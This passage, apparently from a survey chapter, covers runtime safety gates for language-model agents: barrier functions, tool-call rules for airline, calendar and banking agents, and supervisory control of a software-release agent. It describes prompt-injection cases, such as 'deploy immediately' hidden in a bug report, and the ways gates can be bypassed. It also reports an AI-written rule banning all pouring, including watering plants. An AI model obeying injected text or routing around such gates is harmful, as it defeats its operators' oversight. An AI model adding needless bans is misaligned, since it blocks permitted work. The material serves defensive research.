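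Stronger corrections stop more attacks but make the language model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%. It also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 29% to 77% and lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Even at α = 0.01, its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 13%, down from the original model's 25%. The other three models lost little accuracy at that setting.

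Designers can also train a separate barrier function for each kind of harm and combine them. With one barrier for each of 14 categories of risk, the share of harmful replies from Qwen2-1.5B fell from 22.8% to 0.9%. With only a single barrier, the share averaged 4.7%, so a barrier trained on one kind of harm also caught many others.

### A guarantee about a score

Tran and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how the hidden state changes from one token to the next, their correction keeps the state in the safe set if it starts there. If the state starts outside, they prove only that the violation shrinks exponentially. With α at 0.01 per token, the violation may take about 70 tokens to halve, roughly the length of a short paragraph.

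The larger limitation is that the classifier defines the safe set. An engineer could check the car's barrier function, a distance in metres, with a tape measure, but nobody can check a classifier's score this way. If a harmful reply gets a good score, it is in the safe set by definition. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only as far as the learned barriers capture the intended property, and that it is not a strict worst-case guarantee for the text. They also used another classifier to count harmful replies, so its errors affect the percentages above.

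A margin can cover some errors in the score. Singh and colleagues require the toxicity score to stay below its limit by a set amount, ε. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without bound as the distance to the limit, h, shrinks towards ε:

V = log(h / (h − ε))

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.4 at a distance of 0.3 and about 2.4 at 0.11. In 150 simulated runs, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier function. The controller had to act more than 50 times as strongly to achieve this. In 1.3% of runs the score still came within ε of the limit, which the proof rules out, probably because the proof assumes continuous correction while the program corrected at intervals.

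The simulated model had two tokens, each a point on a circle, and the researchers say that nothing in the paper applies to a deployed language model. They also consider a filter that uses a smooth approximation of the real classifier. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation leaves at least 0.06 on the real classifier. This calculation doesn't account for any gap between a classifier's score and the harm a text would do.

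## Office and customer-service agents: rules on tool calls

Most of what an office agent writes does no harm until a program acts on it. When an airline's agent writes "cancel_reservation" and a booking number, the booking doesn't change until another program passes the request to the airline's database. Such a request is a *tool call*. It names a tool, such as an email program or a database function, and gives the arguments the tool needs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the language model reads next. The model then writes another call or a reply.

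A gate checks each tool call before the program runs it. This is easier than scoring free text, because a call has labelled parts. A gate can compare the recipient of an email with a list of addresses, or look up the fare class of a booking, and neither check depends on the agent's wording. A blocked call changes nothing, so the agent can read the reason and try something else. Gates don't cover what the agent tells the customer, since it can give a wrong answer about refunds without calling a tool.

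Many tools do little checking themselves. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline whose cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not whether the fare allows cancellation. The agent was supposed to apply the airline's rules, which were in its instructions. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

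### Hard rules and a ceiling on risk

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give a formal definition of the actions a gate should let through. Somewhat simplified, the admissible set in state s is

{ a : Feasible(a, s) = 1 and Risk(a, s) ≤ ρ }

Feasible is 1 only if the action passes every hard rule. The rules cover the user's authority, the tool, the data involved, the remaining budget, any required approval, and whether the system can record evidence of the action. Another rule requires the agent to save a usable result before it has spent most of its budget. The ceiling ρ is a tolerance that is lower for work with a higher security level.

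To estimate risk, the gate takes each threat's likelihood, multiplies it by the impact and by the share of the threat that existing controls leave over, and adds up the results. Suppose the invoice agent has a 1% chance of paying the wrong account, and a check of the account holder's name catches 80% of such errors. For a $9,000 invoice the risk is

0.01 × $9,000 × 0.2 = $18

If the risk ceiling is $20, the agent may pay this invoice but not one for $12,000, which has a risk of $24. A second check that catches half of the remaining errors would cut that risk to $12, and the agent could then make the larger payment. The agent may not break a hard rule however low the estimated risk, so even if the estimate is wrong, it may not pay an unapproved supplier.

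When one agent hands work to another, Tripathi and colleagues let the second agent take only the actions that both agents are allowed to take. If a planning agent may search and write files, and its helper may search, write files and send email, the helper may not send email on this job. The helper also gets the smaller of the two budgets. Several helpers working at once have to share the remaining budget, because otherwise, if $10 were left, each could spend all of it.

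Tripathi and colleagues prove that their gate is maximally permissive, though this follows almost directly from the definition. They add that the result is relative to the encoded rules, which may be incomplete.

They tested the gate on 1,936 actions, of which 842 broke a rule. The gate blocked, redirected or held for approval 94.8% of the rule-breaking actions, compared with 67.1% for a simpler gate that checked only the user's role and a list of permitted tools. It also interfered with 4.2% of the acceptable actions, compared with 2.1% for the simpler gate, and the share of completed tasks fell from 90.7% to 86.9%. The researchers, most of whom work at Volkswagen Digital Services, assembled the test cases themselves. They didn't report separately how many actions the risk ceiling and the hard rules stopped.

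The gate let 44 forbidden actions through in spite of the proof, which assumes that the gate has the right facts. Tripathi and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed | facts right)

They prove results only about the second term and attribute the 44 misses to the first, for example to a mislabeled confidential document. The car whose brakes were weaker than assumed failed for the same reason.

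### From a leaked appointment to two rules

These definitions don't specify where the hard rules come from. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive them using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields. Analysts use STPA to find accidents that can arise from interactions between working parts, as well as from broken parts.

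Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. It can read the calendar with list_events, change an event with update_event, and send a message with send_email. The user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment as the reason. Every tool works correctly, and nobody attacks the system.

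The analysis starts by asking who has a stake in the agent and what they value. It turns each value into a possible loss, looks for behaviour that could cause the loss, and writes a requirement against it. Developers then have to turn the requirement into a rule that a program can check. For the calendar agent, the steps look roughly like this:

| Step | The user | The other attendees |
|---|---|---|
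| Value | Privacy | Timely news of changes |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They hear of a change too late |
| Hazardous behaviour | The agent puts private details in an email | The agent moves an event without telling everyone |
| Requirement | Notices contain only essential details, unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly notifies every other attendee |
| Rule | No email may contain data that is private to its recipient | One email to each attendee directly follows every update_event |

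The first rule also needs a definition of "private". Doshi and colleagues treat the details of an event as private to everyone who isn't attending it, and anything derived from private information as at least as private. The agent may therefore tell the user's colleagues the new time of the meeting, which they attend, but may not include the title of the medical appointment, which they don't. The gate can apply this definition without identifying disease as a sensitive subject. A language model checking the email would have to recognize that the title was sensitive, and might fail to if the title were vaguer.

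The values that the analysis started from do not appear in the finished rules. Whether such rules still carry values is a separate dispute.

Doshi and colleagues then sort the agent's behaviour into four tiers. The gate blocks private data from reaching send_email. It requires a notice to each attendee after a change. It allows the first such notice without asking, because the user has nothing to decide. It asks the user to confirm if the email is to include private information after all. The required notices are harder to enforce than the other tiers, because blocking a call can't make the agent write an email. But a gate can refuse every other call until the agent has sent them.

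Tracking private data through a language model is also difficult. The agent has to read the whole calendar to find a conflict, and anything it reads may influence everything it writes afterwards. One cautious rule forbids send_email after list_events. If this ban applies to the rest of the task, it also blocks the notices that the second rule requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the system could instead hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email. Developers who accept more risk could allow emails that follow an approved template.

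The gate needs labels to apply any of these rules. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools, but MCP makes these labels optional. Doshi and colleagues want each tool to have labels showing what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. The gate could then block confidential data from any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

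The team checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a stated property. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. The result covers only sequences up to the set length and assumes that the labels are right. The check did not test a real agent. The paper is a proposal, and it leaves the program that would intercept real tool calls to future work.

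### One rule, taken apart

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing such rules and a program that enforces them. Their first example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger, here a proposed transfer, is the event that makes the gate evaluate the rule. The check is a condition, and the exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies when the recipient is not a family member. The response is to show the transfer to the user, who allows or stops it. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action instead, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

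The rule is easy to read because the difficult part is in `is_to_family_member`, a short program that a developer has to write. Suppose the user regularly sends money to their son Bob, and the firm hires another Bob. If the program compares only first names, the rule also allows transfers to the new employee. A careful developer would compare account numbers instead.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on a code-writing agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. They report that their rules caught more than 90% of unsafe programs. In their detailed counts, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. In two categories, with 58 attempts between them, the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those attempts, the share is 333 of 364, or 91%. The researchers then inspected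 the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless.

For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, and success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The gate is also fast, taking about 3 milliseconds to check the conditions for the code agent, whose average run lasted 25 seconds.

OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules from a tenth of the examples. Its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code. They missed some of the rest because o1 listed the sensitive files in its examples but not similar ones. For the robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

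### Compiling a company's written policy

Most companies already have rules for their staff, written in prose. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translates such policies into a gate. A program first splits the document into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each clause five times. Another program then checks whether each proposed rule can work, and the compiler keeps only rules that appear in at least three of the five samples. A final step writes out the remaining rules together with the sentences they came from.

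The language model can't invent conditions. It has to choose from a list that people prepare for each domain, 34 conditions in all for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each condition comes with a short program that evaluates it. From the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the compiler produces a rule with three parts:

- type: forbidden
- condition: the cabin is basic economy
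- tool: update_reservation_flights

The other type of rule is a precondition, which blocks a call until something is true, such as the customer having said yes. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call while a prohibition lets it through, so the compiler uses preconditions for approvals. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and what the user writes, so the agent's claim that the customer has agreed does not count.

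Many of the proposed rules could not have worked. For the shop, the clause "authenticate the user" became a rule that blocked all tools until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. The compiler repairs such a rule by exempting those two tools. For the airline, a rule about confirming changes also covered eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so a customer would have had to approve a check of a flight's status.

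The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. After the program merged duplicates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the shop's 5 could never work. A frontier model made some of the same kinds of mistake, so a better language model doesn't remove the need for checking.

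A rule can pass all these checks and still mean the wrong thing. The telephone company's staff had to confirm that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In conversations that had ended well, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

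Replaying showed that the basic economy rule refused at least four cabin changes that the airline allows. Basic economy passengers may change cabin if they keep their flights, but the same tool changes both cabins and flights. The team's hand-written rules for the airline contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed it.

### When blocking a call helps the agent succeed

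Reddy and colleagues found that a gate can make an agent more successful, though it might be expected to make the agent safer but less useful. They wrote four gates by hand for the simulated airline in τ²-bench, a public benchmark. The gates check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before changing it.

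With the small model GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate on 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 8% to 26%.

The reason is that the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, and the agent usually can't undo it. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still do the right thing. In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. All 16 runs with the gate succeeded, while no setup without the gate succeeded more than once in 16 runs. In another task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five times.

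The individual gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoided the blocked call:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which was predictably right. The baggage gate was wrong 19 times out of 20.

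The gate brought no such benefit in the benchmark's shop, where the tools already reject forbidden changes with an error message. The success rate there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. A company that controls its own tools can therefore build the rule into them instead of using the gate.

With the much stronger GPT-5.2, the same four gates raised airline success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The team did not repeat this test, and the confidence interval for the gain nearly includes zero. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to write them, and they did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions instead.

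### The compiled rules on the same benchmark

Yu and colleagues tested their compiled gates on the airline and the shop, using an open 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. They counted violations with separate hand-written rules, because a gate checked against its own rules would look perfect.

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
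| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks that succeeded | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks that succeeded with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes, and most of the changes it no longer made had been violations. The shop agent was about as active with the gate as without it, but broke far fewer rules. In both domains, the difference in ordinary task success on single attempts is within the range of chance.

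The violation rates depend on how one reads the written policy. Both companies require the customer to confirm a change. If an agent announces three changes and the customer says yes, the gate counts only one as approved. Counting all three as approved lowers the violation rate without a gate to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, and the gate still reduces both. The team also had another language model judge 160 of the calls, and it agreed with their hand-written rules only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements on the encoded clauses, 43 were over how to read the confirmation rule, and most of the others were factual errors by the judge.

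Another design has a language model read the conversation and approve each change. Yu and colleagues built a version of this for the airline and found no significant difference in task success between it and their compiled gate. But the language-model version made conversations take 74% longer and needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. The compiled gate takes a few millionths of a second per decision.

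How much the gate reduces the agent's usefulness depends on the work. For a simulated bank, the team wrote a policy that lets the agent pay only accounts that the user has named or paid before. The policy is meant to stop payments ordered by text that someone has planted in a document, and the gate blocked every payment to an attacker's account. It also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. In another simulated workplace, success fell by as much as 76 percentage points, because much of the ordinary work there involves acting on names and addresses that the agent finds by reading.

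### Rules about where information came from

The rules so far mostly depend on one call and the current facts. To prevent the appointment leak, the gate also has to check whether the text of an email came from the private event. Yu and colleagues describe FORGE, another system from 2026, which keeps a graph of what each step depends on. If the agent summarizes an appointment and puts the summary in an email, the graph links the email to the appointment through the summary.

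FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language that can follow such chains to any length, so a rule can forbid any email that depends, even indirectly, on an event the recipient isn't attending. A language model translates the written policy into Datalog, people review the result, and a separate program checks every action against the rules. On six airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench, the number of successful runs rose from 52 to 88 out of 90.

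That gain is larger than either of the other gates achieved, but this gate's developers selected the six tasks, and selection can make a large difference. Reddy and colleagues measured a gain of 30 points on eight tasks with many forbidden changes, but only 12.4 points on all 50 tasks.

### What no rule covers

A gate applies the same rules every time, so it consistently misses violations those rules don't cover. The NOMOS compiler proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 in the shop's. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 concerned two clauses for which the gate had no rule, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself.

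Some clauses can't become rules of this kind. Reddy and colleagues point out that a gate needs a rule it can check using only the current state and the arguments of the call. It can check "no refund after 24 hours", but "make an exception in cases of hardship" requires someone to judge what counts as hardship.

The choice of tools also limits what rules can express. When the calendar agent calls update_event, the call itself shows roughly what will happen. Wang and colleagues' code agent does everything through a single tool that runs Python programs, so the same trigger fires whether a program deletes a file or adds two numbers. Blocking the tool would leave the agent unable to do anything. The rules therefore have to predict each program's effects from its text, which is much harder than checking a recipient's address. In one category of flaw, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. Tripathi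 and colleagues' gate also did worst, at 79%, on attempts to leave a protected environment, which they attribute to its incomplete classification of commands. A designer can avoid much of this problem by giving the agent several narrow tools instead of one general tool.

### How often to ask

When a rule can't settle a case, the usual solution is to ask the user. But users who see too many prompts can learn to ignore them, as F-16 pilots did with cockpit warnings. Doshi and colleagues cite research on this "security fatigue" and note that some developers review every action their coding agents take, while many let the agents act with little oversight. If a user confirms an action without reading the prompt, the confirmation protects nobody, but the record still shows that a person approved the action.

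None of the experiments here measured this effect. In τ²-bench, another language model plays the customer, and it doesn't get tired or annoyed. This matters for the NOMOS results because the rule about confirming changes caused 61% of the gate's refusals for the airline and 84% for the shop. A real customer who has agreed to three changes and has to approve each one again may start saying yes to everything. Treating one yes as approval of all three would spare the customer two questions, but the customer might approve a change without noticing it.

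Doshi and colleagues would have the agent ask the user for approval only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. The calendar agent could send routine notices without asking, but would need approval if a notice might reveal private information. This depends on the earlier analysis, in which developers identify the possible losses.

### Why narrow agents are easier to specify

The calendar agent has three tools and two groups of stakeholders, and a short analysis was enough to find the main ways it could do harm. Doshi and colleagues chose such a simple agent deliberately. They argue that even stating precise safety requirements for a general-purpose assistant is difficult because its scope is so wide.

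The number of tool combinations also grows quickly. Many of the risks come from one tool's output reaching another, as when the calendar's contents ended up in an email. Three tools can form six ordered pairs, not counting a tool followed by itself. Fifty tools can form 2,450, and longer sequences add more. Labels help because one rule about private data and outside recipients covers every pair of tools with those labels, but someone still has to decide what is private, and to whom, in every kind of work the agent might do.

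A company can often use several narrow agents instead of one general agent. An agent that reschedules meetings, for example, doesn't need access to the payroll. Doshi and colleagues accept that this approach gives up some autonomy and usefulness. For some high-stakes work, they would give an agent very little autonomy or not use one at all.

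## A software-release agent: a supervisor computed from a model of the workflow

Releasing software suits a gate because the job is narrow. A release agent plans a patch (a change to an existing program), runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and deploys the patch to customers. Engineers can model every step of this workflow, so a program can compute which calls the gate should refuse without anyone writing the rules one at a time.

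Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, design such a gate to stop actions that happen out of order or too often. Suppose someone hides the sentence "deploy immediately" in a bug report that the agent reads. The language model may obey it, an attack called *prompt injection*, and nobody can undo the release. A rule against early deployment in the agent's instructions is just more text, which the model may not follow. A classifier judges whether a message looks malicious, and ordinary access control checks whether the agent may deploy at all. None of these defences tracks whether the tests have run or whether an earlier deployment has already used the approval.

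### Events that nobody can refuse

The method comes from *supervisory control theory*, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced in the 1980s for systems that move from one event to the next, such as production lines. A supervisor can disable only certain events, called controllable, and it can't make any event happen. The release agent's tool calls are controllable, while test results, reviewers' decisions and incidents are uncontrollable.

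*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small factory as an example. A machine processes one part at a time and puts each finished part in a buffer that has room for one. The supervisor can refuse to load the machine or to unload the buffer, but it can't stop the machine from finishing a part it has started. The failure set contains the states in which the buffer has overflowed.

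Suppose the buffer is full and the machine is idle. Loading another part doesn't itself cause an overflow, but the buffer will overflow if the machine finishes that part before someone unloads the buffer. Nobody can prevent the machine from finishing, so the supervisor must prevent the loading and allow a new part only when the buffer is empty.

The general condition is called *controllability*. Let L contain every sequence of events that the system can produce, and let K contain the sequences that the designers want to permit, including the beginnings of longer ones. K is controllable if, for every sequence s in K and every uncontrollable event e,

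if se ∈ L, then se ∈ K

where se is the sequence s followed by e. In words, no uncontrollable event may lead out of the specification. If the factory's designers permit every sequence without an overflow, K contains "load, finish, load". The machine can then finish again, which leads out of K, so this K is not controllable.

Tong and Cai (2026) restate the main theorem in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*: a supervisor that permits exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable and observable. K is observable if the supervisor never has to treat two histories differently when it cannot tell them apart.

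If K isn't controllable, a program can find the largest part of it that is. It works backwards from failure, as with the water tank's shield, and removes every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a state already removed. A supervisor that refused everything would be safe too, so Gu and Zhu also remove the states from which the agent can no longer finish. Each kind of removal can make the other necessary, so the program alternates between them until neither removes any more states. The resulting supervisor allows every controllable event that leads to a remaining state. It is maximally permissive, meaning that no other supervisor can allow more while staying safe and always leaving a way to finish.

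### An approval that works only once

Gu and Zhu model the release workflow as a *Petri net*, which consists of *places* that hold *marks* and *transitions* that move them. Each transition stands for an action or an outside event and can occur only if its input places hold enough marks. When it occurs, it removes those marks and adds marks to its output places. The state is the number of marks in each place.

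Take the rule that deployments may never exceed approvals. To enforce it, the designers add one place for unspent approvals. Each approval adds a mark to it, and each deployment takes one away. Here are two approvals and three attempted deployments:

| Event | Unspent approvals before | Result | Unspent approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves | 0 | recorded | 1 |
| The agent tries to deploy | 1 | allowed | 0 |
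| The agent tries to deploy again | 0 | refused | 0 |
| The reviewer approves | 0 | recorded | 1 |
| The agent tries to deploy | 1 | allowed | 0 |

The number of marks always obeys

unspent approvals = initial marks + approvals − deployments ≥ 0

A place can't hold fewer than zero marks, so the rule holds for every possible sequence of events, and no program has to search the states to confirm it. A place that enforces a rule in this way is called a *monitor place*. A monitor place can also enforce a budget of 50 tool calls if it starts with 50 marks and loses one at each call, but it can't ensure that the agent finishes its task before the budget runs out.

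If the company had recorded approval as a flag instead, the second attempt in the table would have succeeded, because reading a flag doesn't use it up. An attacker could then replay an old approval. Marks can also carry data, such as a digital fingerprint of the approved patch. If deployment requires a mark whose fingerprint matches the patch being deployed, the agent can't get approval for one patch and deploy another.

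The gate runs four checks on each proposed call. The call has to correspond to an action in the net, a separate program called the validator has to accept its arguments, the action's input places have to hold enough marks, and the supervisor has to permit the action. The injected "deploy immediately" fails the third check however the attacker words it, because there is no unused approval.

A monitor place is enough when only controllable actions use up its marks. The release agent must also respect a condition that an outside event can cancel at any moment, which requires the backward calculation.

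### Why the rollout needs a second step

An incident, such as a failure in the live service, freezes all releases, and the company forbids publishing during a freeze. A rollout takes time, and the company's servers complete it without further action by the agent. If an incident occurs before they finish, the patch goes live during the freeze, even if the supervisor checked for a freeze before the agent started the rollout. Starting a rollout is therefore like loading the machine when the buffer is full, and a safe supervisor has to refuse every rollout.

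Gu and Zhu computed supervisors for several designs. All three designs below let the agent abort a rollout caught by a freeze, and in all three a freeze can end:

| Design of the rollout | States in the model | States reachable under the supervisor | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, assuming the gate can refuse completion | 30 | 28 | yes |
| One step, completion uncontrollable | 30 | 20 | no |
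| Two steps, completion uncontrollable | 32 | 30 | yes |

The first design works only because it assumes a power that the gate doesn't have. In the third design, the servers prepare the release and then hold it until the agent sends a separate "publish" command. The gate can refuse that command during a freeze, and the agent can then either wait for the freeze to end or abort the rollout.

Every safe supervisor for the second design forbids deployment, so better rules cannot fix it, and the company has to change the deployment system itself. The calculation also helps locate the fault, because the first states it removes are those with a rollout under way.

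In the second design, the computed supervisor also blocks the reviewer's approval, because an approval that the agent can never use would leave the task unfinished. But no gate can stop a person from approving something. When Gu and Zhu also treat the review and the test results as uncontrollable, no supervisor can keep this design safe and still leave a way to finish the task. The two-step design still works under this stricter assumption.

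### When the agent keeps asking

If a supervisor disables an event in a factory, the event simply doesn't occur. But a language-model agent whose action is disabled receives an error message and may propose the same action again, and each attempt uses another call to the language model. Gu and Zhu count these extra calls and find that the maximally permissive supervisor can hinder an agent far more than a stricter one.

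Suppose an agent can finish a task directly or read a file first, and someone has planted an instruction in the file to delete a database. Reading is safe as long as the gate refuses the deletion, so the maximally permissive supervisor allows it. Let a be the probability that the agent proposes to read the file, and b the probability that, after reading it, the agent proposes the deletion at each attempt. The expected number of refusals is

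if the supervisor allows reading: ab/(1 − b)

if it refuses reading: a/(1 − a)

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, this is 49.5 refusals compared with 1. The first number grows without limit as b approaches 1. If the agent may make only 20 model calls, it runs out before finishing in about 41% of runs when it may read the file, and in about one in a million runs when it may not.

The racing drivers who preferred a smoother filter gave one reason not to intervene as late as possible, and retries give another. Gu and Zhu therefore compute a second supervisor, which starts from the maximally permissive one and refuses some further actions. Let J be the expected number of model calls from a given state until the task ends. The stricter supervisor refuses an otherwise permitted action if

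J(after the action) > J(now)

In the example, J is 100 after reading the file and 2 before, so the supervisor refuses the reading.

To calculate J, designers have to estimate how often the agent proposes each action. A wrong estimate can't make the supervisor unsafe, because it only affects which actions are removed from a safe set of permissions, but it can waste calls. If the designers use the estimates from the example but the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of 2. Recordings of an agent without a gate may not give the right estimates. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Shawn Ray, 2026) shows that they need not reveal how well a gate will perform, because blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next.

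The release agent may run its tests and its security scan in either order. In Gu and Zhu's example, it proposes each equally often, and 15% of its proposals are unusable. After the tests but before the scan, it proposes deployment instead of the scan with probability h, perhaps because of an injected instruction. The gate blocks each of these requests, and the agent makes an average of h/(1 − h) of them before it proposes the scan.

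The supervisor can avoid this situation by refusing the tests until the scan has run. One monitor place is enough. It starts empty, the scan adds a mark, and the tests take it. This adds about 1.2 refusals (exactly 20/17) at the start, when the agent proposes the tests too early. It saves

½ · (h/(1 − h) − 3/17)

refusals later. The factor ½ is there because the agent would have run the tests first only half of the time. The 3/17 is the expected number of refusals between the scan and the tests when the scan comes first, all due to unusable proposals. The saving equals the cost at h = 43/60, or about 72%. Above this threshold, putting the scan first reduces the total number of refusals. The extra refusals caused by premature requests are:

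| When the agent asks too early | Either order allowed | Stricter supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| After the tests, h = 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| After the tests, h = 0.98 | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| After either check, h = 0.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

In the last row, the agent makes premature requests whichever check comes first, so fixing the order doesn't help. The fraction 43/60 depends on the assumed 15% and the even split between the two checks, so it isn't a property of real agents.

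The calculation of refusals also assumes that a refusal doesn't change how likely an agent is to make the same request again. A real agent may learn from the error message, repeat the same call forever or give up. The gate also has to hide the list of permitted actions, since an agent that saw it could choose from it. Gu and Zhu note that hiding the list slows down an attacker probing the gate. *MENTOR* (2026) instead describes a gate that returns advice with each blocked call, such as a step that has to come first or a corrected argument. This could save a well-behaved agent many retries, but a hijacked agent would receive the same advice.

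### From the net to the running system

The safety proof is about the Petri net. It carries over to the running system under four assumptions, and Gu and Zhu give examples of how each can fail:

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The net's initial state matches the real system | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
| Every later step in the net matches what really happens | The gate mistakes a call that deletes the live database for one that deletes a test copy |
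| Any state outside the net's failure set is safe in reality | The designers left leaked credentials out of the failure set |
| No important action or outside event bypasses the gate | The agent calls the deployment service directly, or an incident goes unreported |

The first and third assumptions hold only if the people who write the model include every fact that matters for safety. A company can keep the agent from bypassing the gate by running the agent in a closed environment and giving the passwords for its tools only to a trusted program.

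Keeping the net matched to reality at every step is harder. Gu and Zhu consider the program that translates the agent's text into transitions the most error-prone part. Each action and its record in the net must also take effect together, with no outside event in between, which is probably difficult when the deployment service runs on other machines.

Outside events are perhaps the hardest to secure, because confining the agent doesn't ensure that people report incidents. The gate can check the incident system for a freeze before each release, but this works only if that system is up to date. If the gate receives an event that the net doesn't allow in its current state, it stops all actions and calls a person, but it can't respond this way to an event it never receives.

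The factory shows how a proof can fail to guarantee safety when the model omits a single fault. If an attempt to unload the buffer fails, the part stays there, but the supervisor records the buffer as empty. It then allows another part in, and the buffer overflows. Shih and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 list plausible faults for this factory. It listed 18, and the supervisor remained safe with 15 of them present at once. Such a list can help engineers find gaps in a model, but it may also omit faults.

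### What was calculated and what was run

The deployment results and refusal counts come from calculations on a net with 20 places and 18 transitions. A larger workflow may be much harder to handle, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

Gu and Zhu also ran a simulation, using a script in place of a language model. The script proposed the correct next step most of the time. It proposed a later step too early with 15% probability, and an injected instruction made it propose immediate deployment with a probability they varied from 0 to 50%. They ran 10,000 trials at each setting and compared the gate to having no protection and to using a classifier that missed 10% or 30% of the injected proposals.

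With the gate, the script completed every task and never deployed without approval, but the gate refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per trial. With the classifier, about 15% of trials ended in an unauthorised deployment even without injections, because the script sometimes proposed deployment when it should have asked for approval, and the classifier had nothing malicious to detect.

These results illustrate the design but don't test it much. The gate can't allow a deployment without an approval mark, so the result of zero such deployments was certain in advance. All the tasks succeeded because the script always continued with the right step after a refusal. No incidents occurred, so the simulation never tested the rule about freezes. Unlike the airline gates, this one has no published trial with a real agent, and nobody has measured how often such an agent would abandon its task.

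Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only which actions occur, in what order and how often. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a permitted call may have harmful arguments, such as a patch with a hidden backdoor, an attacker's address or a password. They leave checking the arguments to the validator, which they don't analyse, and to the tests and reviewers in the workflow. If a reviewer approves a malicious patch, the fingerprint on the approval only ensures that the agent deploys that exact patch.

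### "Never" and "eventually"

A gate that can only allow or refuse actions cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program and stops it when necessary can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that something must never happen. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, so it can enforce a rule only if it can identify the step that would break the rule before that step happens.

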